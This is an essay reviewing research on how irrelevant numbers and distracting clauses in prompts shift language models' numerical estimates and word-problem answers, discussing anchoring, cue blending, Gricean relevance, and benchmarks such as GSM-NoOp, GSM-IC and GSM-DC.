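The second half of the study is about numbers in the context. Takagi and colleagues put $k$ example questions with correct answers before the question the model had to answer. Their sample prompt gives the areas of four other towns, all between 120 and 135, and then asks for the area of Sapporo. Sapporo covers about 1,120 square kilometres.

The researchers asked 1,000 questions about each of six attributes: birth year, death year, start of work, area, elevation and population. They then calculated the partial rank correlation between the model's answer and the mean of the example answers, controlling for the true answer. The correlation rose with the number of examples in all four models and was lower in the larger models.

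This is evidence that numbers about other towns affect the answer. However, a rank correlation measures how regularly answers move with the examples, not how far. If a model's answers would otherwise match the true areas almost perfectly, shifts of 1% could produce a high partial correlation. The anchoring index measures how far answers move, and later anchoring experiments use it with numbers unrelated to the question.

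### Are the example answers irrelevant?

The example answers are to the same kind of question as the one about Sapporo, although Takagi and colleagues describe them as irrelevant. An area of 131 for Anaheim implies that the unit is square kilometres, and four similar answers suggest a typical size for a town. Someone unsure of Sapporo's area could reasonably use both clues.

Models do seem to use example answers in this way. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B estimate used-car prices, insurance costs and students' chances of admission. The estimates were worst when random numbers replaced the example answers, and adding more of these examples made them even worse. With the real answers, the models gave better estimates than without examples, even when the prompt left out what the figures described. If models learn from example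 answers, we should expect more examples to have a stronger pull on their estimates.

The weaker pull in larger models has a similar explanation. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, compare models with an ideal observer who averages uncertain information according to its reliability. Applied to Sapporo, the rule would be

$$E = \frac{\tau_m m + \tau_c c}{\tau_m + \tau_c}$$

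where $m$ is the area that the model recalls, $c$ is the typical area that the examples suggest, and each $\tau$ is the precision of that information (one divided by its variance). If the memory is four times as precise as the examples, the examples get a weight of 0.2. If the two are equally precise, the weight is 0.5. A larger model that recalls more facts accurately should therefore rely less on the examples, without any difference in how it represents size.

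Ma and colleagues warn that much simpler rules also produce a pull towards the average, so the pull alone does not show that a model reasons like this. They therefore test whether the pull changes as it should, for instance by blurring an image to make the current evidence less reliable. A comparable test for Takagi and colleagues' prompts would separate facts that a model reliably recalls without examples from facts that it does not. If the model uses the examples sensibly, they should mainly pull its answers about the facts it recalls poorly, whereas simple blending should affect its answers about both kinds.

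To test the blending view, the examples would have to be about a different attribute from the question, such as populations before a question about a mountain's height. If both quantities share a scale, large populations should raise the model's estimate of the height.

### Averaging or the pull of one number

A correlation with the mean also does not show that every example has an effect. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists known biases in how models use examples, including a preference for recent answers, a preference for the most common answer, and copying. Any of these could produce such a correlation.

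Suppose that a model uses only the last of $k$ example answers. Let $W$ be the variance of the answers within a prompt and $B$ the variance of their typical level from one prompt to the next. The last answer then has a correlation with the mean of

$$\sqrt{\frac{B + W/k}{B + W}}$$

With eight examples and $B$ nine times as large as $W$, this is about 0.96. If the typical level is the same in every prompt, $B$ is zero and the value is 0.35. When the answers in each prompt are as close together as in the Sapporo example, a model that averages them is therefore almost impossible to distinguish from one that uses only the last.

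Takagi and colleagues tried a wider range of answers. With eight examples the correlation fell slightly, which they attribute to smaller differences between the means of different prompts. This is plausible, but the correlation would also fall if the model relied on one number. Sorting the answers in ascending order made no systematic difference. That result does not rule out a preference for the last answer either, because in a narrow range the last answer is close to the mean in any order.

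A better control would vary the example answers independently and estimate a separate weight for each position in the prompt. In a simple version, one prompt gives the answers 100, 100, 100 and 500, and another gives 500, 100, 100 and 100, so the mean is 200 in both. If the model averages all four equally, its estimate should stay the same. If it relies on the last answer, its estimate should be higher for the first prompt.

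Equal weights would still not show that a model blends the numbers, because a model that copied one randomly chosen example on each run would also give each position the same weight on average. Copying would be visible in the individual answers, because each would be exactly 100 or 500.

### From the activations to the answer

Takagi and colleagues also looked for the effect of the examples inside the models. They used prompts with eight examples and applied each attribute's probe to the activation at the final question mark. The probe's readout correlated with the mean of the example answers after they controlled for the true answer. In the Llama models, this correlation rose in the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined. In the Qwen models, it fell at first, rose slowly and peaked again in the late layers.

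The readout also correlated with the model's final answer, but less strongly, and the gap was wider in the larger models. The examples therefore shift the activations along directions that carry information about size, as blending requires, but the answer follows that shift less closely in larger models. Takagi and colleagues did not alter the readout to see whether the answer would change, so the model might represent the typical size of an answer at the question mark but retrieve Sapporo's area in another way.

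Experiments that alter activations show that a clear representation of size may have little effect on a model's answers. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) asked models which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". In layer 5 of Llama-3-8B, shifting activations along a direction associated with size changed the probability of the answer about four times as much as shifting them in a random direction. In layer 23, where the numbers were arranged most clearly by size, the ratio was only 1.2. The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral-7B, with ratios of 2.9 and 2.3.

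Even the effect in layer 5 was small, at less than three percentage points. Cacioli also notes that his probe fitted perfectly in every layer, because it had only 26 numbers to fit and 4,096 entries to fit them with. Many other directions would have fitted equally well, and one of them might have had a larger effect in the late layers.

### Is there a common scale?

Some evidence supports the view that models represent a number's size independently of how the number is written. Wu and colleagues found neurons that tracked the size of numbers in all 17 models they studied. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, many of the neurons that responded most to mid-sized numbers responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen".

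Cacioli found that the distances between numbers in the activations roughly followed the differences between their logarithms, so that 10 is about as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. On such a scale, the blending view predicts that an even blend of 10 and 1,000 would be about 100, whereas their ordinary average is 505. The rank correlations reported by Takagi and colleagues can't distinguish between these two kinds of average.

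But a model's representation of size may differ between contexts. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained probes to read the size of numbers in Mistral-7B. The typical error was 2.3% on an artificial set of numbers in different notations and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. A probe trained on one kind of text did much worse on another.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared the numbers 1 to 9 in tasks such as counting, comparison and addition. In Qwen2.5-Math, the directions that represented numbers in one task usually captured less than a fifth of the variation in another. The numbers were still arranged similarly in most tasks, and a linear transformation could largely turn one arrangement into another. Two quantities could therefore have the same ordering from small to large without blending, because a change along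 one set of directions hardly affects the position along the other.

Results with units also challenge this view. Cacioli found that equal amounts in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", produced less similar activations than different amounts in the same unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues asked models to pick the larger of two quantities, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. If a model converted both to a common scale, the difference on that scale should predict its preference. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, this difference explained 69% of the variation in its preferences, while two cruder cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 82%.

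For nearly equal lengths, the figures were 2% and 76%. The 2% is low partly because the true differences in these cases are all close to zero, but the 76% shows that the model's preferences still followed the two cues. Changing the activations associated with either cue also shifted the answers in the expected direction.

If irrelevant quantities blend in the same way, the written number may affect an estimate more than the amount it stands for. For example, describing a path as 1,200 m long could raise an estimate, while describing the same path as 1.2 km long could lower it.

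## The view that models use a number because the prompt suggests it matters

On the dilution and blending views, an irrelevant number has an effect as a by-product of how a model processes text. The third view is that the model uses the number because people rarely mention one for no reason. On this view, a model does select among the numbers in a prompt, but it selects those the writer probably wanted it to use, whereas a researcher who adds a distractor counts as relevant only those the correct calculation needs.

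### Why an extra number looks relevant

The argument comes from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) describes conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to follow maxims. Two of these are "Be relevant" and not to give more information than the exchange requires. Grice illustrates the second with mending a car, where somebody who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

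Listeners expect remarks to be relevant, so when one seems irrelevant, they look for a reason behind it. In one of Grice's examples, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener wonders what the speaker means, perhaps that the friend is easily tempted. Grice also notes that surplus information can mislead, because listeners may think it has a particular point. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later proposed a "presumption of relevance". As *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises it, listeners may presume that whatever somebody deliberately communicates is worth the effort of processing.

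An invented example shows how strong this inference can be. Suppose that one in ten facts about Jack's pens matters to the question, and that a writer mentions 90% of the facts that matter but only 1% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a mentioned fact matters is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.91$$

If the writer mentioned both kinds of fact equally often, the probability would stay at 0.1.

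School problems strengthen the expectation that a number matters, because solving them usually requires every number given, and schoolchildren often learn to use them all. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, assert that the problems in models' training data contained only necessary information. They use this to explain why models fail on problems with unnecessary information, but it is also a reason for a model to treat a number as relevant.

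Still, Grice's maxims apply only when nothing indicates otherwise. An examiner already knows the answer and may set traps, so a reader who recognises a test has less reason to assume that everything in it is relevant.

### Apple's test with one added clause

The best-known evidence is GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. They then made 50 versions of each template, for a set of 5,000 problems called GSM-Symbolic. For GSM-NoOp, they added statements to the templates that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer. They gave the models eight worked examples and had them reason step by step.

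The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models. The middle column is for a version of the problems with two added clauses that do affect the answer.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | Two added clauses that matter | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
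| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 65%, is for Phi-3-mini. It is the drop in percentage points from the model's score of 83.7% on the full GSM8K test. Relative to its GSM-Symbolic score, Phi-3-mini fell 62.7 points, losing more than three quarters of its correct answers.

Adding two clauses that required extra work harmed these five models less than adding irrelevant material did, although the reverse was true for some of the weakest models in the study. Added length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the harm. The stronger models could usually use a new clause when the problem required it, but they often failed to ignore an irrelevant one.

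Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. They observe, for example, that models often turn a statement about a discount into a multiplication regardless of context. This explanation is similar to the third view, since in both the errors come from experience with problems in which every number has a use. The two differ on whether a competent reader might make the same mistake.

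Some critics dispute a different result from the same paper, that accuracy falls when only the names and numbers change. *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) argued that several of the paper's findings were not statistically significant. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-evaluated 20 open models and also found the statistical evidence weak. But chance can't explain the falls on GSM-NoOp, where GPT-4o lost 31.8 points, about seven times the 4.5-point variation between sets of 100 problems.

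### How reasonable were the wrong answers?

Mirzadeh and colleagues published three of their GSM-NoOp problems, and the case for a reasonable misreading is not equally good in each.

This view is strongest for a problem about a bakery order of 10 sourdough loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A "how much, if" question normally implies that the condition affects the answer. The correct answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. One of the two responses described its result as the cost of what the buyer would keep.

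In another problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, so the small ones count. Still, the word "but" does suggest that the clause qualifies the count, and a grower might throw away undersized fruit.

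The third answer is hard to defend. Liam buys school supplies for $291, and the task is to work out what he should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year. A presumption of relevance can explain why a model tries to use a number, but it doesn't justify every use. Even a reader who was sure that the 10% mattered should not have applied it to today's price.

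### Examples that ignore the extra clause

If a model uses an extra number because its presence in the prompt suggests that it matters, showing the model that such numbers are irrelevant should stop it from using them. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to show this in two ways, both using the eight worked examples in the prompt.

In one experiment, the eight examples in the prompt were other versions of the same problem without the added clause. This made little difference to several models, though some weaker ones improved considerably. Mirzadeh and colleagues expected the examples to make it clear that the clause was irrelevant. But a reader who had seen eight problems without the clause might also conclude that the ninth included it for a reason.

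The other way was a fairer test. The examples were eight other GSM-NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant clauses. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This counts against the third view, since a reader who assumed that every clause mattered should have dropped that assumption after eight such examples. However, both models are small and may be poor at learning a rule from examples.

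### The audited re-run

Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp problems, so later researchers have had to write their own. In March 2026, Benjamin Sturgeon repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. He has since shared his data on Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, using Apple's three published examples as a guide, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 and an Opus model then labelled each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labelled only 117 as truly irrelevant.

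On the unaudited set, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's test. On the 117 problems that passed the audit, it fell by 0 to 2 points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Progress since 2024 can't explain the difference, because one of the three models was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Sturgeon concludes that the models judged reasonably, since a questioner who mentions that some apricots are unusually small probably wants the reader to take that into account.

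His scoring may also have marked some sensible responses as errors. As in Apple's test, only the last number in a response counted, so a model that answered 190 kiwis, then added that there would be 185 without the small ones, would get no credit.

The audit is the weakest part of the re-run because it may have removed hard distractors along with ambiguous ones. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off" in a problem about a later total, but rejected "though last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each". Both clauses are about the past, and many readers would ignore both, but the second is more tempting because it gives an alternative value for a quantity that the calculation needs. The audit might well have rejected Apple's problem about last year's prices, although that question is plainly about the current price.

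The labelling could also be circular. If a model labels as ambiguous the clauses it would tend to use, the remaining clauses will be ones that models ignore anyway, and accuracy will hardly fall. Having people label the clauses without seeing any model's answers would avoid this problem.

The two auditors agreed poorly. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the distractors and Opus kept 36%, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement may come from GPT-5.5 being stricter, though, because kappa for keep-or-reject decisions can't exceed about 0.40 at those rates. If Sturgeon calculated kappa on those decisions, Opus also kept roughly 100 of the 117 that GPT-5.5 kept. The fall was also indistinguishable from zero on Opus's larger selection of about 340 problems. This makes the result less dependent on one auditor's standards, although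 an Opus model had also written the distractors.

With 117 problems and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is around four points either way, so the audited test could have missed a real loss of three or four points, but not a loss of 30 points.

Sturgeon acknowledges that his distractors may be easier than Apple's or different in kind. He replies that the unaudited set produced almost the same fall in accuracy, which suggests the two sets are similar. This is weak evidence, because very different distractors can lower accuracy by the same amount. His better argument is that the errors follow the auditors' labels, so the models must be responding to what a clause says and not just to another number. He doesn't claim that the models "truly reason", since the problems need only elementary arithmetic. The re-run is a blog post without peer review, but its code and data are public,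 so other researchers can check it.

### The same number in a different clause

The earlier comparison by Qu and Gomes showed that the same number lowers accuracy more in a plausible but irrelevant clause than in neutral filler. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three plausible clauses for each template, and the researchers chose one that could distract the models without affecting the calculation. The table shows how many percentage points each clause lowered accuracy, first when the models reasoned step by step and then when they had to answer immediately.

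| Model | Neutral, with reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Neutral, immediate | Plausible, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.2 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.6 | 30.3 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 2.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 7.9 |

When the models reasoned step by step, the plausible clause hurt performance three to seven times as much as the neutral one. The third view predicts this, because the plausible clause gives a reader some reason to use the number.

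The difference was much smaller when the models answered immediately. For Llama and Gemma, the neutral clause reduced accuracy by at least two thirds as much as the plausible one did. Without written reasoning, the presence of a number may therefore account for more of the lost accuracy, which fits dilution or blending better. This evidence is limited because the models solved only 12% to 24% of the original problems this way, so their accuracy could not fall far.

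These results are also hard to reconcile with Sturgeon's. Qu and Gomes picked their clauses by hand to be irrelevant, yet accuracy fell by 16 to 30 points when the models reasoned. GPT-4o may be better at ignoring such clauses than the three models they tested, but the clauses probably differ too. Either some of the hand-picked clauses are ambiguous, or Sturgeon's audit threw out clauses that are clearly irrelevant but tempting to use. Qu and Gomes have released their data, so giving their problems to GPT-4o and to people would help decide between these explanations. Neither study tested a model newer than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

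Artificial problems leave less room for ambiguity. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) generated problems from graphs that specify which quantities depend on which, then inserted distractors at chosen points. Models still made more errors with the distractors, so reasonable differences in how a question is read probably don't explain every failure.

### Marking the number as random

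Grice distinguishes between quietly violating a maxim, which can mislead the listener, and openly opting out of it. A researcher who slips a distractor into a problem quietly violates a maxim, while someone who describes the number as random in the prompt openly opts out, which removes the reason to think the number matters. In the calculation about Jack's pens, the probability that the number is relevant would then drop from 0.91 to 0.1.

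The third view therefore predicts that a number will affect the answer less when the prompt marks it as random. A test could put the sentence "2 of the pens are blue" after either "A computer picked this fact at random" or a label of the same length, such as "Jack's teacher wrote this fact down". Dilution and blending, in their simple forms, predict no difference, because both versions contain the same number. Their defenders could reply that the label changes how much attention the number gets, but the model would then be treating numbers differently according to how relevant they seem, as the third view claims.

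The model might have learned from its training text that numbers described as random rarely affect an answer, so a difference would not prove that it reasons about the writer's intentions. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* used a less specific cue than describing a number as random.

In that 2023 paper, the instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" did not identify which information was irrelevant. Experiments on numerical estimates are closer to the proposed test because they describe the same number as either random or reliable.

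The third view also predicts that each irrelevant number will have less influence when a prompt obviously contains many of them. An unnecessary number looks deliberate in a three-sentence school problem but not on a delivery form with fifty others. The dilution view instead predicts that answers will get worse as irrelevant numbers accumulate.

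## Whether irrelevant numbers end up in answers to word problems

Most studies of word problems measure how far accuracy falls when researchers add an irrelevant sentence, but only the wrong answers or the written steps can show whether a model used the irrelevant number in its calculation. It also helps to test added text that contains no number, because if accuracy falls by a similar amount, the number was not the cause.

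### GSM-IC

Much of the later work builds on GSM-IC, a test from the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. The researchers took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and inserted one irrelevant sentence into each, just before the question. They produced 58,052 problems by varying the sentence, and used 4,000 of them to test Codex and a version of GPT-3.5, both now several generations old.

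When Codex reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% with the irrelevant sentence added. The sentence's irrelevance may not explain the whole fall. Codex solved only about 60% of a wider sample of GSM8K problems with the same prompt, so the researchers had picked problems on which it did unusually well. Some of its correct answers were probably fragile, and almost any change in wording could have made them wrong.

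The added sentences varied in whether they were about the problem's topic, whether they mentioned a stranger or a relative or neighbour of one of its characters, and whether they contained a number similar in size to the others, meaning within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution. The table gives Codex's accuracy in per cent when it was prompted to reason step by step, to split the problem into subproblems first, or to write a short Python program.

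| Added sentence | Step by step | Subproblems first | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 63.1 | 70.8 | 44.1 |
| Different topic | 80.7 | 83.4 | 63.5 |
| Character's relative or neighbour | 68.3 | 77.0 | 50.7 |
| Stranger | 76.6 | 78.2 | 58.4 |
| Number of similar size | 70.2 | 77.2 | 54.3 |
| Number of very different size | 74.6 | 77.8 | 54.5 |

Topic mattered most and the size of the number least. An answer that wrongly includes 5,000 counts as one error, just like an answer that wrongly includes 8, so Codex could have been using the numbers even though their size mattered least. The effect of topic fits both the view that models use numbers that look relevant and the narrower version of dilution, in which text that resembles the problem competes most strongly for attention.

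### Three wrong answers to one problem

The paper prints three responses to one GSM-IC problem, and they show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model used the irrelevant number. In the problem, a bar of soap costs Maria $8 and lasts her 2 months, and her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. The question is how much Maria will spend on soap in a year. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48.

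| Prompting method | Calculation | Answer | Uses the neighbour's 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 8 × 12 | $96 | No |
| Subproblems first | 8 × 10 × 12 | $960 | Yes |
| Program | 8 × 2 × 12 | $192 | No |

The model that answered $960 made its mistake before doing any arithmetic. It began by listing two subproblems, starting with how much Maria spends on soap every 10 months, which the question does not ask for or require. It then stated that Maria buys a new bar every 10 months. In the terms used earlier, this is substitution, because the neighbour's interval replaced the 2 months that a bar lasts.

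The model made two more mistakes after the substitution to reach $960. Buying an $8 bar every 10 months costs $9.60 a year on average. But the model, having already used the distractor as the interval, also used it as a multiplier. It multiplied 8 by 10 and described the resulting $80 as Maria's spending every 10 months, contradicting its previous line. It then multiplied the $80 by 12, as if it were a monthly amount.

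The other two answers are cases of general disruption. In the step-by-step response, the model repeated the sentence about the neighbour and then did not account for each bar lasting two months. It had solved the original problem correctly with the same method, so the extra sentence evidently caused the error, even though its number wasn't used in the calculation. The program multiplied by 2 instead of dividing.

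The researchers call using the irrelevant number a common error but do not report how often it occurs. The same template appears in their data with several different numbers, so the data would allow the test described earlier, in which only the distractor changes. For instance, if the neighbour shopped every 5 months, the $960 should become $480.

### Checking each step

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* introduces GSM-DC, a test that makes it easier to detect when a model uses an irrelevant quantity. A program generates each problem from a graph of quantities, so the researchers know which quantities are on the path to the solution and which are distractors.

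In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets there are. The problem also includes two irrelevant sentences, one giving the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and the other defining the number of seafood shops as the sum of the three relevant quantities.

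The researchers score each solution in three ways. Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities the model has already defined. Path accuracy ignores arithmetic mistakes but requires the solution to include every necessary quantity and no others. The third measure checks only the final answer.

One study tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. The models had more help than an ordinary word problem gives, because the prompts included five worked examples and a list of the relevant dependencies.

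Path accuracy also fell as distractors accumulated. This is better evidence of integration than a fall in ordinary accuracy, but it isn't conclusive, because a solution can fail the path test without using a distractor to reach its answer. It fails if it leaves out a necessary quantity, or if the model calculates the number of seafood shops but never uses it.

Final answers stayed correct more often than the steps did, so many of these detours may have been harmless. But the test uses arithmetic modulo 5, in which only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 4 × 4 makes 1. With only five possible answers, a guess is right a fifth of the time, and nobody can trace a wrong answer to a particular distractor by its value.

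The paper also claims that errors grow as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of about 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems. That exponent doesn't fit the paper's own step-accuracy figures, because it would raise the error rate from 57% with one distractor to above 200% with fifteen. The reported accuracies with one and fifteen distractors imply an exponent of about 0.13.

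### Newer sets of distractors

Several later tests use more varied distractors but report mainly accuracy. In *Cutting Through the Noise*, Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to add irrelevant variables to word problems. The models they tested on the resulting collection, ProbleMathic, lost about 26% of their accuracy on average, a relative loss equivalent to falling from 80% to 59%, for example. Accuracy fell by up to 24% on GSM-8K-Adv, which they made from GSM8K in a similar way. They attribute the losses to "numerical noise", but an added clause introduces new words and a new subject as well as a number.

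Some of these distractors are also easy to spot. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, cite a GSM-8K-Adv problem about a pet shop's stock of cats that also gives the humidity before and after a sale. They argue that a model could learn to ignore every sentence about humidity without understanding any of the problems. For their own set, they have a language model write distractors about things already in the story and revise them after a series of checks. In one problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and the distractor is that a medium pizza has 12.

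The pizza problem would suit a test of integration. The correct answer is that Albert eats 48 slices. A model that added one medium pizza would answer 60, and a model that assumed he had bought two would answer 72.

Other distractors in the set are not clearly relevant or irrelevant. Yang and colleagues give their generating model the example of a $25 restaurant bill with a $5 service charge on bills above $26. The charge doesn't change the answer, but a solver has to compare the bill with the threshold to know that. A model that uses the 26 for this comparison has handled the number correctly.

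*BanglaMATH* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) is one of several projects that have tested distractors in Bangla. It collected about 1,700 problems from Bangladeshi school materials. Of the five models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 scored at least 80% in all three school grades, and distracting information easily misled both. The prompt asked for the answer without any steps, so we can't tell from the responses how the models reached their wrong answers.

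*GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) summarises DistractMath-BN's results for seven models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Ordinary models lost up to 41 points, while models trained for reasoning lost 14 to 20 points, although they used five times as many tokens. These models are all small, and irrelevant clauses may be harder to recognise in a language that is scarce in training data. Both top models in *BanglaMATH* did better when the problems were in English.

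None of the studies in this section tested a model from the second half of 2026. The most recent frontier model in the word-problem tests discussed so far is Claude Opus 4.6, in Sturgeon's repeat of GSM-NoOp. Paul and colleagues published their own Bangla test with inserted distractors in July 2026, but the six models they tested are older open ones such as Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-120b.

### Distracting text without numbers

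*Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) compared long irrelevant filler with short added details. The filler consisted of Wikipedia pages, news articles and financial statements, and filled up to 90% of a model's context window. The details made the story livelier, for example by calling a woman who eats omelettes a fitness enthusiast, and the published examples contain no new numbers. Accuracy fell by an average of 56 percentage points with the filler and 7 with the details.

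Much of this loss came from models giving no answer, which weakens the evidence that the amount of irrelevant text matters. With filler, the models gave no answer about 30% of the time, often because they repeated themselves endlessly. Llama-3.1-8B never answered, which accounts for its entire loss of 75 points. In a published example, a model asked to work out how many apps were on a tablet instead began to describe an American military medal and the International Date Line. The filler had distracted it from the question, but no irrelevant number had entered its calculation.

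The prompt also introduced the filler as context that the model "may find useful", which suggested that some of it might be relevant. The results varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 62.5 points with filler and none with the added details, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 3.6 points with each. The average for filler covers ten of the thirteen models, because the researchers could not send such long prompts to the three Claude models.

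The 7-point loss with added details suggests that extra text can lower accuracy even when it adds no numbers. The estimate is rough because each test used a fresh random sample of 56 problems, usually with one response to each, so 7 points is about four problems per model. The models also wrote the details, some of which may have accidentally changed a problem.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used GPT-4o to search for unrelated sentences that made DeepSeek V3 give wrong answers when added to the end of a problem. They selected three that also caused errors in the stronger DeepSeek R1 and tested them on 225 mathematics problems. The table shows each model's error rate as a multiple of its rate without the addition.

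| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Always save at least 20% of your earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Could the answer be around 175? | 2.0 | 1.24 |

The paper's abstract claims that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the paper's table the sentence had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter. The two sentences with numbers did more harm to R1, but they also differ from the cat sentence in other ways. One gives financial advice and the other proposes an answer.

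The headline result, a threefold increase in errors, is also doubtful because a problem counts as failed if any of the three additions leads to a wrong answer. R1's error rate was 1.5% normally and 4.5% by this measure. If the 1.5% refers to single responses, three independent attempts at the unaltered problem would include at least one error about 4.4% of the time, so the combined rate adds little evidence beyond the separate rates for each addition.

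The published examples are more informative about integration. In one, Kim spends $25,000 to open a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers her costs in 10 months. Her monthly revenue must be $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000. With the advice about saving 20%, the answer became $4,625. Rajeev and colleagues print only the final figure, but it's exactly what results if Kim sets aside a fifth of her profit and pays off the shop with the rest:

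$$\frac{2{,}500}{0.8} + 1{,}500 = 4{,}625$$

This is a clear case of integration, and the model seems to have used the 20% in a way that makes some sense in the story. The answer of 185 kiwis in GSM-NoOp is similar.

In the cat example, the added sentence about cats disrupted the answer even though it contained no number to use in the calculation. The problem is to find the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips when the first two are heads. With the sentence added, the answer changed from the correct 7/128 to 7/32.

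The third example Rajeev and colleagues list is a correct answer, not an error. Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. Bob therefore weighs 160 pounds and Jim 40, since 160 − 120 = 40. After the hint about 175, the model changed its answer from 171.43 to 160, moving away from the hint and to the right answer. If the answer key contains other mistakes like this, some of the counted failures may be successes.

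The most careful comparison is still the earlier one by Qu and Gomes, who matched the length of the problems and found that a filler clause hurt Llama-3.3-70B's performance more when it contained a number. Numbers themselves therefore seem to do some harm, at least in that model, but much of the harm in the other studies comes from text that distracts for different reasons.

### Longer reasoning

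Writing out the steps can help a model identify a number as irrelevant, but it also creates more opportunities to use that number. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this with very easy questions in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Each prompt starts by mentioning two things, such as an apple and an orange, and ends with a question about how many fruits there are. The correct answer is always 2. Between the opening sentence and the question, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, which were either numerical statements, such as ones about probabilities, or snippets of Python code.

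All the models were almost always right on the numerical version when they did little or no reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, though it also tended to write less. DeepSeek R1 did worst. On problems with five distractors, when it chose how long to reason, it was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest.

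The figures for R1 do not show that long reasoning causes errors. Gema and colleagues ranked five responses to each question by length, and a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly. A second experiment avoids much of this problem by telling the models how much to think. Claude Opus 4 again became less accurate with more reasoning, but R1's accuracy no longer fell steeply. The causal claim is therefore well supported for Claude Opus 4 but only weakly supported for R1. One complication in the second experiment is that telling a model to think hard may suggest that a question is harder than it looks.

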